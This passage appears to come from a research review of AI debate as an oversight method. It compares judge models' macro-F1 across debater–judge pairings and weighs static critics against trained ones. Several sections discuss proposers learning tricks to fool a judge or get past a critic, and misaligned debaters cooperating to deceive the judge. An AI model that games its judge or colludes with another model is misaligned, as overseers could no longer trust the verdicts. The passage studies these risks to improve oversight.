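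They scored the judge by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. It uses the same four counts as the Matthews correlation coefficient, where TP and TN are the judge's correct verdicts and FP and FN its mistakes:

F1 for correct answers = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN ÷ (2TN + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater's solo score | Judge's solo score | Debate's gain in macro-F1 |
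|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

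The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. The first falls to 7.3 points with the simpler prompt, so the gains on the three successful pairings range from about 7 to 16 points.

The critic's opening message accounted for the whole gain. On those three pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it saw any rebuttals. A second consultant, added to match the extra computation on the programming problems, didn't help either. It raised macro-F1 by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one. Unlike the speakers in the double consultancy that Arnesen and colleagues tested, who defended opposite answers, each consultant here argued for its own solution, so neither gave the judge a reason to doubt the other.

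A gap in general ability between debater and judge doesn't explain which pairings gained. The larger gpt-oss and Qwen models were better programmers than their judges by about the same margin, yet only the Qwen judge benefited. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that difference doesn't explain the gains either.

The results are consistent with how well the critic classified solutions compared with a judge working alone. For gpt-oss the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and for the smaller Qwen pair it was better by only 0.7 points, so neither judge had much to gain from its critic. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of its critic's.

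The judges also differed in how often they worked through the problem themselves. Elasky and colleagues read samples of correct verdicts and found that the successful judges did so at least 78% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% once a critic was present, when it started summarizing the two sides instead of checking them.

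There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the data can't show which condition matters more. The debater and judge also came from the same developer in every pairing. A judge from another developer might share fewer of the debater's blind spots, or might understand its arguments less well.

When the judge is the weak point, another inexpensive option is to add more judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested groups of three to seven judges. A weighted vote among people who had read a debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. With AI judges, no method of voting or discussion gave a significant improvement, even in the larger groups.

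### Whether macro-F1 favours debate

A judge can raise its macro-F1 by rejecting more answers, without getting better at telling right from wrong. If 74 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 74% and a macro-F1 of 0.43, while one that flips a coin has an accuracy of only 50% but a macro-F1 of 0.47. Consultancy makes judges accept too many answers and a critic makes them accept fewer, so some of debate's advantage could come from the choice of measure.

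Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 over plain accuracy because most of the answers were correct, and a judge that always agreed with the proposer would have scored high on accuracy.

Their other figures suggest that the effect is real. On the three successful pairings, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers under debate, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. A judge that had only become stricter would have rejected more of both. When they recalculated the results as plain accuracy, the gains were smaller than in macro-F1 but still substantial, at 7.6 points for Qwen, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Claude.

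Accepting fewer wrong answers also helps training more than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the proposer to repeat the mistake, while rejecting a correct one usually just wastes a good example.

A bigger difficulty in applying these results to debate training is that the critic wasn't rewarded for winning. It agreed with solutions it assessed as correct, so its agreement gave the judge useful evidence. The Google DeepMind critic largely stopped confirming correct solutions during training, so giving the proposer and critic opposite rewards may remove the quality that made the critic useful here. This favors leaving the critic untrained, provided that the proposer doesn't learn to write wrong solutions that the critic accepts.

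### What could go wrong with a static critic in training

Neither of these experiments trained a proposer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should focus on learning, since a developer can have a protocol that certifies an answer and still not know how to train a model to produce it. Better verdicts will probably, but not certainly, improve the training signal.

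The biggest gap in the best-of-N evidence is that each question is treated separately. Suppose Sonnet tries some trick on the judge in one solution out of a thousand. The trick has only a 5% chance of appearing in a pool of 50 solutions, and a success there has no effect on the next question. A training run of 100 steps with 512 debates each would sample the trick about 50 times even if the model never became more likely to use it, and each success would make it more common. The fake remarks in the Google DeepMind baseline probably spread this way.

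Arcadia Alignment cites evidence that best-of-N and reinforcement learning follow similar curves when accuracy is plotted against the judge's approval, though reinforcement learning reaches higher approval. Some of its own curves with a critic were starting to bend downward at the strongest selection it tried, and a trained critic could begin to make a difference there.

Kenton and colleagues found that runs with frozen critics did no better than the RLAIF baseline, so they reached the opposite conclusion to Arcadia Alignment. Their test is more relevant because the proposer was learning. But they don't say which model served as the critic, how many runs there were, or whether accuracy fell late in training or never rose above the baseline. A late fall would mean that the proposer had learned to get past the critic, while accuracy that never rose above the baseline would suggest that the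 critic had been useless from the start.

The frozen critics in the Google DeepMind experiments could plausibly have been useless. At the start of training, the proposer solved slightly fewer problems than the judge did alone. If the frozen critics were about that good, they may have been no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and under the condition that Elasky and colleagues propose, they shouldn't have helped. In the Arcadia Alignment experiments, the critic was a much more capable model than the judge. Both findings could therefore be right, and training may be needed mainly where prompting doesn't already produce a critic that has more knowledge than the judge.

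This explanation would be easy to test with a stronger frozen critic. If correct, it would also weaken the case for debate training somewhat, because a developer could use the best available model as a critic instead of training one. A company training its most capable model has no stronger model of its own to use, so it would need a frozen copy of that model to be good enough.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind have another objection to using debate only after training. In their post, they point out that a debate gives an accurate verdict only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. The team recommends training models to debate first, even if the developer aims to monitor finished models. A separately developed critic might make such cooperation less likely, though none of these experiments tested for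 it.

The Qwen researchers expected forthcoming work from Arcadia Alignment to suggest that a static critic may outperform a trained one. In the best-of-N results, the two performed about equally. The group says it will compare them in full training runs, and those results may be available soon.

### Opponents that improve without a reward for winning

A critic can also change during training without being rewarded for winning. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), one model answered a question, argued against its own answer, decided whether the objection was sound, and answered again. Training rewarded the two answers and the decision, but never the objection. Because the objections came from the model being trained, they changed as it learned, and the model had no incentive to make them misleading or weak.

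When eleven other models challenged them, the trained models gave up fewer correct answers than models with ordinary training. The difference was 25.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36.1 for Gemma-2 9B. Replacing substantive objections with empty disagreement, and dropping the part of the reward that depended on those objections, removed between half and two thirds of this gain.

With this approach, the developer still trains only one model and doesn't have to balance two opposed players. But the rewards came from an answer key, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with a judge that makes mistakes. And the gain was in how the model responds to a challenge, whereas debate training is meant to improve its first answer.

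In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the trained critic but added a separate validator to check its criticisms. They designed the method for tasks such as open-ended writing, where checking a response against every relevant standard would cost too much. The critic identifies a likely fault, and the validator checks only that. The critic gets no reward for a false criticism, however forcefully worded, which removes the incentive behind the spurious critiques in the Qwen experiment. The method needs a validator that can reliably judge whether each criticism is correct. Where one exists, a trained critic could save money overall by reducing the amount of checking.
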